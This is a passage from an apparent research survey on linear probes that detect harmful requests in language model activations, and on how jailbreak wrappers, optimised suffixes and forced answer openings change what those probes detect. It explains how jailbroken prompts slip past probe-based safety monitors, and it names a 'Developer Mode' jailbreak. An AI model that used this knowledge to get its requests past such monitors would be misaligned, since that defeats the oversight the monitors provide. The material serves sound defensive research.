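Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, were still at least 94% accurate on the familiar datasets. This fits the earlier finding that word counts alone can nearly solve the task. On AdvBench, first-layer probes did worst in all three models, but probes on every layer missed more than half of the requests, so choosing a better layer could not make up for poor training data.

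Performance on the familiar datasets was also a poor guide to which layer to choose. In every model, probes did better on these datasets at the middle layer than at the last, but by at most 0.3 points. In Llama, choosing the middle layer would have lowered recall on AdvBench by 10 points.

### An early probe that separates harmless prompts

A probe can work well on its training data while detecting something other than harm, and this may be more likely in an early layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested probes at layers 8 and 16 of Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model. They trained both on the same pool of prompts, so the training data cannot explain why the results differed.

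The layer-16 probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93. The layer-8 probe separated two collections of harmless prompts from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. When each probe's threshold was set to block 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions, the layer-16 probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests and the layer-8 probe blocked 21%. Alotaibi and Ahmed retrained the probes for Llama-2-7B and found a similar gap, 94% versus 44%.

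Comparing a probe's scores on two harmless collections is a useful check at any layer. Suppose a probe gives three cooking questions scores of −3.0, −2.5 and −2.0, and three programming questions −1.0, −0.5 and 0.2. Every programming question scores higher than every cooking question, so the AUC between the two sets is 1. A probe that measured only harm would give an AUC near 0.5. However, one collection may contain more borderline requests than the other, in which case a good harm probe would also separate them to some extent.

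The layer-8 probe misses too many plain harmful requests to be useful in the jailbreak test. However, the study covers only two depths in two models, and better-matched training prompts might improve the layer-8 probe.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The risk that a probe mixes harm with refusal also depends on the layer. It is greatest where the two have similar directions.

*HARC* measured the cosine between the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were closest near layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. At layer 27 they were nearly perpendicular.

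Suppose the harm and refusal directions both have length 1, and an attack moves the activation 5 units against the refusal direction, with no other effect. At a layer where the cosine between the directions is 0.8, the attack lowers the harm score by 5 × 0.8 = 4. At a layer where the cosine is 0.1, it lowers the score by only 0.5. If harmful prompts normally score 3 above the threshold, the probe would still flag them at the second layer but not at the first. The result at the first layer would look like a failure to recognise harm, although the attack had acted only on refusal.

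This is a reason to prefer the later layers of Llama for a recognition probe, but the evidence has two limits. First, *HARC* took the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and the refusal direction at the last prompt token, so the angle between them reflects token position as well as depth. Second, it computed both directions from the same 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless prompts, which do not separate refusal from harm. The paper treats the direction at the last prompt token as refusal because removing it stopped models from refusing in earlier experiments.

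*HARC* also offers a way to choose layers by their geometry instead of by accuracy. It computes harmfulness and refusal directions over the prompt and again over the first 32 tokens of the answer, then gives each layer a score:

layer score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the answer) × |cos(harm in the prompt, harm in the answer)| × |cos(refusal in the prompt, refusal in the answer)|

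A layer scores highly when harm and refusal point in different directions and each keeps the same direction from prompt to answer. Factors of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 give a score of about 0.40, while factors of 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 give about 0.07. The method uses this score to choose which layers to modify in safety training, which for Llama were layers 25 to 28. The score doesn't measure how well the harm direction classifies prompts, so a probe study would need to test that separately.

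### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Choosing the layer with the highest test score introduces selection bias. Suppose the probes at all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on 100 prompts. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 88% by luck alone, about 2.07 standard errors above the true accuracy. The extra 8 points would disappear on new prompts.

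In a real model, probes on neighbouring layers tend to misclassify the same prompts, because each activation contains the sum of everything the earlier layers added. If the measured accuracies of every pair of layers had a correlation of r, the expected inflation would be multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.9 that factor is about 0.32, so the expected inflation falls from 8.3 points for independent layers to 2.6.

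| Test prompts | Standard error | Apparent best accuracy, independent layers | Apparent best accuracy, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 88% | 83% |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 84% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 83% | 81% |

The bias is more serious when a researcher chooses the layer by looking at the attacked prompts. Suppose the probe at every layer has a 50% chance of firing on each attacked request the model obeys, and the researcher has 100 such requests. If errors are independent across layers, the highest recognition rate among the 32 layers would be about 60% and the lowest about 40%. The researcher could then use the same data to claim either that the model usually recognises the harm or that it usually does not. To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the layer before scoring the attacked prompts.

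### Nested cross-validation

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer using one set of prompts and test the probe on another. With only a few hundred prompts, this leaves little data for either purpose. Nested cross-validation uses the prompts more efficiently. It repeats the split so that each prompt is tested once, at a layer chosen without using that prompt.

Tsatsos applied it to the eight groups of XSTest prompts described earlier:

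1. Set one group aside as the test group.
2. Take six of the remaining seven groups and compute a difference-of-means direction at every layer. Score each direction on the seventh group.
3. Repeat step 2 until each of the seven groups has served once as the scoring group, then average the scores for each layer.
4. Choose the layer with the highest average.
5. Train a logistic regression probe at that layer on all seven groups, and test it on the group from step 1.
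6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until each of the eight groups has been the test group, and report the average result.

For Llama-3.1-8B, this means computing 32 × 7 × 8 = 1,792 difference-of-means directions, which takes little compute, and fitting only eight logistic regressions. However, the best layer for a difference of means may not be the best one for logistic regression.

The groups contain different types of prompt, so the procedure favours layers where the direction also works on a new type. A random split could favour a layer that mainly distinguishes familiar phrasing.

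The final average estimates how well the whole procedure performs, including the choice of layer. It does not estimate the performance of any single layer, because the chosen layer can change from one test group to the next. For Llama, the chosen layers ranged from 12 to 23, and for Qwen2.5-14B from 27 to 45. The choice varied less for Qwen2.5-32B, where layer 43 was chosen in six of the eight rounds. A wide range suggests that many layers perform about equally well, so a claim that harm recognition happens at one particular layer would need stronger evidence.

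Tsatsos also repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model, the median of the eight choices. The study's main question was how much AUC changes when a probe trained on a base model is applied to a later version of that model. For versions trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, the change ranged from −0.011 to +0.010 with nested selection and from −0.013 to +0.011 with fixed layers. The conclusion was the same with both methods. The fixed layers still have selection bias on XSTest, because every group helped to determine the median. The OR-Bench results avoid this problem because those prompts were not used to choose the layers.

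### Choosing a layer for new attacks

Nested cross-validation gives a reliable estimate of the probe's performance on prompts like those in the dataset, but the layer it selects may not be the best one for attacks in an unfamiliar style. An alternative is to choose the layer where the probe performs best on attack templates held out of training.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared choosing the layer by its score on new templates with choosing it by its score on the training distribution. In Mistral-7B, the paper reported, the new-template score selected layer 11 and the training score selected layer 1. The probes used activations from the first few tokens of the answer, after a forced opening, so they did not test whether the model recognised the request while processing the prompt. Mitra later stated that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical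 results unsupported, so the comparison is not evidence for either rule.

Researchers still have good reason to test layers on unfamiliar prompts, because Wang and colleagues' scores on familiar data were nearly the same for the middle layer and the last. If the unfamiliar prompts are attacks, the final test needs different attack templates. Otherwise the researchers have again chosen the layer by looking at the test data.

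## Choosing the token position

A probe reads one activation at a time, so a researcher has to choose a token position as well as training prompts and a layer. The choice can reverse the result, because the same probe can classify a prompt as harmful at a token partway through and as harmless at the last token.

### Why the score changes along a prompt

As described earlier, an activation can reflect only its own token and the tokens before it. If x₁ to xₜ are the first t tokens of a prompt, the activation at token t is:

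hₜ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

The XSTest prompts "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" both begin with "How can I kill a", so their activations are identical in every layer through the word "a". Any probe must therefore give them the same score at "kill", although only one of them is harmful. Their scores can differ only from the token after "a" onwards.

For the same reason, an attack cannot change the activation at any token that comes before the text it adds.

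| Where the attack adds text | Last token of the harmful request | Last instruction token | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request (many role-play frames) | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| After the request (optimised suffix) | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| At the start of the answer (forced opening) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

"Unchanged" assumes that the added text does not alter how the request splits into tokens. Persuasion and obfuscation attacks rewrite the request itself, so they can affect all three positions.

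The last instruction token is also the last token of the request in a plain prompt, but not always in an attacked one. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a request about stealing a car is followed by an optimised suffix that ends with the word "blindness". A probe at the last instruction token therefore reads the activation at the end of "blindness", several words after the request. In their example of a role-play template, the request comes last, so the last instruction token is still the end of the request.

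The last instruction token also varies from prompt to prompt. It may be a full stop, a question mark or part of a word. If harmful and harmless training prompts tend to end differently, a probe can pick up this difference. The last prompt token avoids the problem because it is the same every time.

### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues compared the two standard positions in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first tested how the models responded to harmful AdvBench requests with and without the chat template's closing tokens, which follow the user's text.

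| Model | Refused, full template | Refused, closing tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The requests were the same in both conditions, so the closing tokens must contribute to refusal. When asked for a tutorial on manipulating people, Llama 2 without these tokens wrote a cheerful piece about magicians' tricks. But all three models refused most requests even without the closing tokens, so these cannot be the only source of refusal. Removing them also gives the model an unfamiliar format, which could lower refusal for other reasons.

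In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues examined the model's activations on four groups of prompts, chosen to separate harmfulness from refusal. The prompts were harmful and harmless requests, each split by whether the model refused or obeyed, and none were jailbreaks. The harmless requests that the model refused came from XSTest, and included one asking how to "strangle options" to make more money.

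At each layer and position, they averaged the activations of the refused harmful prompts to get one cluster centre, μ₁, and those of the obeyed harmless prompts to get another, μ₂. They then scored the activations from the two remaining groups:

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

A positive score assigns the prompt to the refused harmful cluster, and a negative score assigns it to the obeyed harmless cluster. For example, if the refused harmful centre is at (3, 1) and the obeyed harmless centre is at (1, 2), an activation of (2.5, 1) has a cosine of 0.998 with the first and 0.747 with the second. Its score is the difference, 0.25, which places it in the refused harmful cluster. An activation of (1, 1.5) scores 0.789 − 0.992 = −0.20, which places it in the obeyed harmless cluster.

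This rule is a linear probe. Dividing each centre by its length and subtracting the second from the first gives the weights w, and s(h) always has the same sign as w·h. The constant b is zero, so the boundary passes through the origin. Zhao and colleagues note that zero may not be the best threshold, since the clusters are likely to overlap.

The two groups on which harmfulness and refusal disagree switched clusters between the positions:

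| Group | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, obeyed | Refused harmful | Obeyed harmless |
| Harmless, refused | Obeyed harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, prompts clustered mainly by harmfulness, whether or not the model refused them. On average, this held in all three models and across layers. At the last prompt token, prompts clustered mainly by whether the model refused them. This clustering began in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

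Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the last instruction token and every closing token of the template, averaging the scores over layers 9 to 20. Both groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models only at the last instruction token, so moving the probe by one token can change what it measures.

The choice of prompts may explain part of the contrast. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench when the prompts included the full template. To find enough harmful prompts that the models obeyed, Zhao and colleagues added Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request, including some that models often answer. The refused harmful prompts came only from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Some obeyed prompts may therefore have resembled harmless ones at the last prompt token because they were milder or worded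 differently. The models refuse less often without the closing tokens, so more obeyed examples were available for the last instruction token, and the obeyed group may have differed between the two positions. This objection applies less to the result for refused harmless prompts, because the harmless cluster included XSTest prompts that the model answered.

### What silence at the last prompt token can mean

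If activations at the last prompt token mainly reflect refusal, a probe there will tend to give a low harmfulness score whenever the model is about to comply, even though the model may have recognised the harm. Treating that low score as evidence that the model missed the harm would then be circular in the same way as using refusal labels. Correct harm labels do not prevent this, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful plain training prompts and almost none of the harmless ones, so a probe can fit the labels by detecting refusal.

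Several earlier studies found that jailbroken prompts resemble harmless ones at the last prompt token. Zhao and colleagues point out that the resemblance may arise simply because the model accepts both.

The last prompt token carries information about more than refusal. Kwon trained harm probes there by logistic regression, and one result is hard to explain if the probes detected only refusal. SmolLM2-1.7B complied with 37% of the plain harmful requests. If the probe could not distinguish those requests from harmless ones, the AUC could have reached only about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.82, even with every refused request ranked correctly. The measured AUC was 0.990, which refusal alone cannot explain, though some of the increase may come from the difference in style between AdvBench and Alpaca.

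In the other result, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while Kwon's probe fired on only 12%. If both rates apply to the same prompts, the probe did not fire on at least about four-fifths of those the model refused. A probe that detected only refusal would have fired on most of them.

The two studies may disagree because they find their directions differently. Zhao and colleagues' score mostly reflects the largest difference between the two centres, which at the last prompt token may well be refusal. Logistic regression can give more weight to a smaller difference if that separates the labels better. The studies also use different models and prompts. A low score at the last prompt token could therefore mean that the model did not recognise the request as harmful, or that the probe is measuring refusal. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by reporting the probe's scores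 on plain harmful requests that the model obeys and harmless ones that it refuses.

The importance of a position also depends on the layer. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of changes that would make a model refuse a jailbreak it had obeyed. They matched each token of the jailbreak with a token of the original plain request, which the model had refused. They then replaced components of the jailbreak tokens' activations with the corresponding components from the plain request, one at a time, until the model's first output token matched that of its original refusal. The components came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many, often interpretable, directions.

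In Llama-3.1-8B, the method needed about six changes on average. At layer 3, most of the changes were to the user's text. At layer 7, they were not strongly concentrated in any one place. By layer 15, they had shifted towards the template's closing tokens, though some were still in the user's text, mostly on punctuation. Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. This fits the idea that the model first processes the request at the request's tokens and only later uses the result at the closing tokens.

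In one jailbreak that told the model it was in "Developer Mode", two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One, at a closing token, strengthened a direction that is active on harmful requests. The other, at a punctuation mark in the user's text, weakened a direction associated with harmless programming questions. Harm-related information at the closing tokens can therefore affect refusal, at least in this case. However, the experiments measure what restores refusal, and a token can affect refusal without being the best place to read harmfulness. Matching the first output token is also only a rough substitute for checking the whole answer.

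### Wrapped requests that the probe misses at the end

Doda examined a practical consequence of reading only the last prompt token. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system in which a probe at that position controls whether a separate refusal component runs. If the probe does not flag a request, that component never runs.

As described earlier, the probes caught about 95% of held-out plain requests from Sorry-Bench but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. They also detected at least 99.2% of plain AdvBench requests and 96.2% of plain HarmBench requests, so the losses came with the templates, not with unfamiliar harmful requests.

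Larger probes did not reliably detect more wrapped requests. Doda's probes first compress each activation to 64 numbers, which might have caused some of the misses. Doda also tried widths up to 1,024. At the largest width, detection rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% in Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3.

Doda then measured how much of the average difference between the missed jailbreaks and the harmless training prompts lay in the directions that the 64-number probe could detect. Those directions accounted for 3.5% of the difference's squared length in Llama, 2.4% in Mistral and 3.2% in OLMo3, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between harmful and harmless training prompts. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would average 64/4,096, or about 1.6%. The missed prompts therefore differed from harmless ones mostly in ways the probe could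 not detect.

That result is partly due to how Doda selected the prompts. A missed jailbreak is by definition one that the probe scored as harmless, so it should differ little from harmless prompts in the directions the probe uses. The activations of missed jailbreaks still differed from those of harmless prompts, but the wrapper's style could have caused this, so the measurement does not show that the remaining difference represents harm.

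#### Reading the probe at the request itself

Doda applied each frozen probe to other tokens in the same prompts to find out whether the harm was detectable earlier. The analysis located the original request by searching the wrapped prompt for the request's exact sequence of tokens.

| Model | Missed jailbreaks (of 900) | Request located | Average highest score within the request | Average score at the last prompt token |
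|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 | 87 (35%) | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 | 65 (55%) | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo3-7B | 328 | 127 (39%) | 0.946 | 0.121 |

In every prompt where Doda could locate the request, the probe fired somewhere within the request but not at the last prompt token. Doda concludes that the evidence of harm appeared early and was no longer available to the probe by the end of the prompt.

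The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The search located only 35% to 55% of the requests, and the others may behave differently. For example, a template that changes the request's wording would defeat an exact search and might also weaken the probe's response. The score within a request is also the highest over several tokens, so the probe has several chances to fire. For Llama, the highest score anywhere in a harmless XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as the average within located harmful requests, so a high score somewhere in a request is poor evidence that the request is harmful.

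Doda compared the missed jailbreaks with 50 plain Sorry-Bench requests and 50 plain AdvBench requests per model. These also reached very high scores within the request, but their average score at the last prompt token stayed between 0.889 and 0.996, so the drop at the end is not typical of harmful requests. But the missed jailbreaks were chosen for their low final scores, so some contrast with unselected prompts is inevitable. Doda did not test a harmless request in the same wrapper, which would make a better comparison.

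### Taking the highest score over all tokens

Checking every token and keeping the highest score can catch a harmful request wherever in the prompt it produces a high score. When Doda tried this, it flagged 100% of the jailbreaks in all three models, but it also flagged 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so it could not distinguish the two.

Checking more tokens creates more chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a 100-token prompt would trigger at least one 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a 15-token prompt 26% of the time. XSTest prompts are mostly single short questions, so chance errors at this rate would not flag all of them. The probe must therefore fire far more often at intermediate tokens than at the end.

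Harmless prompts can score high when the probe is run across many tokens, for two likely reasons. First, Doda trained the probes only at the last prompt token, so the training did not constrain their scores at other positions. The average activation at a noun or a comma may lie on the harmful side of the boundary regardless of the topic. Second, the opening tokens of the chat template could produce high scores. Kumar and Ahuja note that these tokens come before the user's text, so their activations are the same for every prompt. If the search for the highest score includes them and even one scores above the threshold, every prompt will exceed it. Doda does not report which tokens produced the high scores on harmless prompts.

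Any probe that is moved away from the token position where it was trained needs to be retested at the new position, on harmless as well as harmful prompts, before its score there can be interpreted.

### Scoring the whole sequence

Doda had more success modelling how activations change over the user's text. The method first reduces each activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It then describes the sequence with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the sequence moves between a few hidden states, each producing values from its own probability distribution.

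Doda fitted one two-state model to plain harmful prompts and another to plain harmless ones. A new prompt's score depends on which of the two gives its sequence of activations, z₁ to z_T, the higher probability:

score = (1/T) × [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, and its log probability is −4,000 under the harmful model and −4,100 under the harmless one. The score is 100/50 = 2, which favours harmful. Dividing by the number of tokens, T, stops the score from growing just because a prompt is longer. Doda set the threshold using only plain training prompts, not jailbreaks or XSTest.

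| Model | Jailbreaks flagged, last-token probe | Jailbreaks flagged, sequence model | Harmless XSTest flagged, last-token probe | Harmless XSTest flagged, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model caught more jailbreaks than the probe and raised fewer false alarms on XSTest. It flagged 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe had missed, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo3. It did not require locating the request in the prompt, as scoring within the request did. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from following the order of the activations, because the sequence model also trains on every token of the user's text and averages over them. Either change might help a simpler classifier.

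A more serious concern is that the sequence model may detect unusual text rather than harm. Both of its halves learned from plain prompts, so wrapper text is unfamiliar to each, and the score depends on which half assigns it the higher probability. The half with the more spread-out distributions tends to do so. For example, consider two bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A value of 6 is atypical of both, but its log density is −18.9 under the narrow curve and −6.1 under the wide one. If plain harmful prompts varied more than plain harmless ones, the sequence model could therefore flag almost any strange prompt as harmful.

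XSTest cannot rule this out, because its harmless prompts are short, ordinary questions without wrappers. Doda checked whether the scores simply tracked prompt length and found rank correlations between −0.03 and 0.48 within each set of prompts. Length therefore does not fully explain the scores within a set, but it may still explain the difference between long jailbreaks and short questions. Testing harmless requests in the same wrappers would again settle the question.

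Doda presents the sequence model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. The study has a single author and covers three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Doda does not report which jailbreaks the models obeyed. The model may have been about to obey some of the missed prompts, in which case the probe's failure to flag them at the end could reflect compliance, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest.

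### Attacks that begin after the prompt

When an attack forces the model's response to begin with set words, a probe at the last prompt token still detects harmfulness. The attack cannot change that result, because it adds its words after that token. Kwon, who studied the opening "Sure, here is", points this out and does not count the persistent signal as a discovery.

The attack reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 100% to 3%. The probe's average score of 0.975 on the requests the model obeyed describes the plain prompts, without the attacker's opening. Kwon tried six affirmative openings, which left refusal rates between 0% and 37%, but the probe's scores on a given set of prompts are necessarily the same for all six.

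The pattern was similar in the other main models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain | Refused, forced opening | Average probe score, obeyed harmful | Average probe score, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The attack was weaker but still effective in two larger models. Refusal fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium (14B parameters).

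Under a forced-opening attack, the recognition rate at this position adds little to the probe's ordinary recall. If a model obeys all 100 harmful requests in a test and the probe fires on 95 of them, the recognition rate is 95%, the same as the probe's recall on those requests without the attack. Kwon reports that a monitor at this position would catch every attacked request without flagging any harmless Alpaca prompts, but notes that this result only measures the probe's accuracy on plain prompts. Safety filters that read the user's input are also unaffected by forced openings.

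The argument from construction does not determine the result of one of Kwon's comparisons, which tests whether differences in the signal between prompts predict which ones the model obeys. Nearly every request succeeds under the full attack, so there is almost no variation to study. With the weakened opening described earlier, the probe's score had some predictive value. Prompt length and the number of alarming words had almost none (AUC 0.50 to 0.54), and adjusting for both left the probe's AUC at 0.73. The sample of 70 requests is small, and Kwon did not control for their topic or severity. The study also has a single author, and most of its experiments used models with under 4 billion parameters.

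Kwon's argument applies to any reading taken before the attacker's text. An optimised suffix can't affect a probe at the last token of the original request either, because the suffix comes later. If that probe fired, it would show that the model had represented the harm before it processed the suffix, but not whether the signal was still there afterwards. To test that, the probe has to read a token whose activation the attack can change, such as the last prompt token for a suffix or a token in the answer for a forced opening.

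## Counting recognition: thresholds, false alarms and control prompts

Once a researcher has fixed the training prompts, the layer and the token, the jailbreak test comes down to the recognition rate, which as a probability is:

recognition rate = P(probe fires | harmful request, attack succeeded)

Failed attacks need a separate count because the test is meant to explain why the model complied, which it didn't do in these cases. If the probe fires mostly on requests that the model refuses, the rate over all attacked prompts will overstate how often the probe fires when the model complies.

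Alotaibi and Ahmed gave 800 attacked prompts to Llama-2-7B, with and without a filter that blocked every prompt on which their middle-layer probe fired. The probe fired on 514 prompts (64%), but most of these would have failed anyway, so almost the same attacks succeeded with the filter as without it (the correlation was 0.965). Because the filter leaves the model's other answers unchanged, this correlation implies that the probe fired on only about 4% to 7% of the attacks that succeeded without the filter. One in eight of the prompts came from a search designed to evade this probe, so that figure is not typical of ordinary jailbreaks.

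The count also depends on how the researcher decides that an attack succeeded. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same answer to an automated grader twice, the two verdicts disagreed 4.7% of the time. On 618 answers, most chosen because they were hard to grade, a human annotator found 494 successful attacks and the automated graders found 402. Grading errors can bias the recognition rate in either direction. Suppose a grader marks 100 attacks as successful, but 20 of them failed. If the probe fires on 40 of the 80 real successes and on 18 of the 20 failures, the measured rate is 58% instead of 50%.

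### Harmless requests in the same wrapper

A high recognition rate may only mean that the probe fires on the jailbreak wrapper. To check, a researcher can put harmless requests in the same wrapper and count how often the probe fires.

Suppose a researcher puts 200 harmful requests in a role-play frame, and the model obeys 120 of them. The probe gives these results:

| Prompts | Number | Probe fires | Rate |
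|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, wrapped, attack succeeded | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| Harmful, wrapped, attack failed | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Harmless, wrapped | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Harmless, plain | 100 | 3 | 3% |

The recognition rate is 70%, or 78% if failed attacks are included. The probe flags only 3% of plain harmless prompts, but it flags 55% of harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrapper. The 70% rate is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognised the harm than the comparison with plain prompts suggests. When both have the wrapper, the probe flags harmful requests only 15 percentage points more often than harmless ones. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 2 to 28 points.

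The model may have recognised harm in more than 15% of cases. If the wrapper alone makes the probe fire on 55% of prompts, the request can make a difference only in the other 45%. Harm made the probe fire in a third of those (15/45), assuming that the wrapper affects harmful and harmless requests equally. In the 55%, the probe would fire anyway, so its result can't show whether the model recognised harm.

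The control works best when the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in topic and phrasing, and when the model complies with them. If the model refuses some wrapped harmless requests, a probe that partly detects refusal may fire on them and make the control rate too high. Attacks that rewrite the request have no wrapper to reuse, so the researcher has to run the same rewriting procedure on harmless requests.

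A probe may fire on a wrapper that tells the model to ignore its rules, whatever request the wrapper contains. That may suit a developer who wants to block attacks, but it is a false alarm in a test of whether the model recognises a harmful request.

### Comparing each request with its plain version

A researcher can also measure how far the attack moves the score of each request:

shift = score of the attacked prompt − score of the plain request

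Some harmful requests score higher than others even without an attack. Taking the difference between a request's scores with and without the attack removes that variation. It also shows changes that don't affect the firing rate, such as a drop from 8 to 1 when the threshold is 0.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this shift in Vicuna-7B, for an attack that places fluent framing sentences before the request. The attack lowered the middle-layer probe's scores for harmful requests by an average of 66.4 points. Although the probe had an AUC of 0.93 on plain prompts, it flagged none of the 300 attacked ones. Their search favoured prompts that the probe did not flag, so it selected for this result. But even the highest-scoring attacked prompt, at −10.5, was 5.3 points below the threshold of −5.2.

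The drop could mean that the attack hid the harm from the model, or that the framing sentences lower the probe's score for any request. Scores for harmless requests with the same framing would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't report them. If the framing lowers scores by an average of 3.0 points for harmful requests and 2.5 points for harmless ones, only the 0.5-point difference is specific to harmful requests.

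### Why AUC and recall can disagree

As the earlier example showed, an attack that lowers every score equally can reduce recall to zero without changing the AUC. But the AUC can fall if the researcher compares attacked harmful prompts with plain harmless ones. Suppose three plain harmful requests score 3, 2 and 1, three plain harmless ones score −1, −2 and −3, and the threshold is 0. The table shows how three wrappers could change these scores.

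| Effect of the wrapper | Harmful, wrapped | Harmless, wrapped | Recall | AUC against wrapped harmless | AUC against plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1 | −1, −2, −3 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Lowers every score by 4 | −1, −2, −3 | −5, −6, −7 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raises only harmless scores, by 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the probe ranks every wrapped harmful request above every wrapped harmless one, so the harm remains decodable along the same direction, even though the probe never fires and this looks like a complete failure of recognition. Comparing the wrapped harmful requests with plain harmless ones would hide this separation, because the AUC would be 0.5.

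In the third row, recall and the AUC against plain harmless prompts are both perfect, but the probe can't separate harmful from harmless requests inside the wrapper. Only the comparison with wrapped harmless requests shows this failure.

### How much a shifted threshold could explain

A badly placed threshold may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' probes missed most of the plain harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. These requests could have scored below the threshold but still above harmless ones, as in the second row of the table. A lower threshold would then have separated the two. Wang and colleagues report neither AUC nor individual scores, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

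The results for Dolly, the harmless test set, make it unlikely that this is the full explanation. A probe that ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would flag a larger share of the harmful prompts at any threshold. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data. One probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones. Lowering its threshold would catch some harmful prompts but also add to its false alarms.

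A shifted threshold could explain more of the failure in the other five combinations. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 29.0% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 14.0% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, so it was at least more likely to flag the harmful ones.

Even the Gemma result doesn't show how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones overall. The Dolly prompts that the probe flagged all scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so 10.2% of the harmful-harmless pairs are in the wrong order. The order of the other pairs is unknown, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. Working out how much of the collapse came from the threshold and how much from the direction would require the individual scores.

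Later studies show that a probe can have low recall on HarmBench and still rank its prompts fairly well. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, held out each of 17 datasets in turn and trained on the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC over all held-out predictions was 0.912, but accuracy on HarmBench was only 43% at the last instruction token and 65% at the last prompt token. The AUC pools all 17 datasets, so it doesn't show how well the probe ranked HarmBench prompts.

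*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) addresses this by ranking the prompts in each harmful dataset against the same pool of harmless prompts, which gives an AUC even for datasets with no harmless prompts of their own. The AUC for HarmBench on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.81, so a randomly chosen HarmBench request scored above a randomly chosen harmless prompt about four times in five, although Fomin's similar probes had missed many of these requests at their default threshold. Both studies trained their probes on many datasets, so their results don't establish the AUC of Wang and colleagues' probes, which were trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset.

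David and Fomin raised the HarmBench AUC to 0.91 by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the input, and reading the probe at the end of that instruction. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the average ranking about as much as "malicious" and "benign". The method may suit a monitor, but it is less useful for studying recognition because it measures what the model represents when told to classify the prompt, which may differ from what it represents when it simply answers. If the harmful dataset consists of jailbreaks and the harmless pool lacks the same wrappers, a high AUC may only show that the probe detects the wrappers, as in the third row of the table.

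### Thresholds that do not transfer

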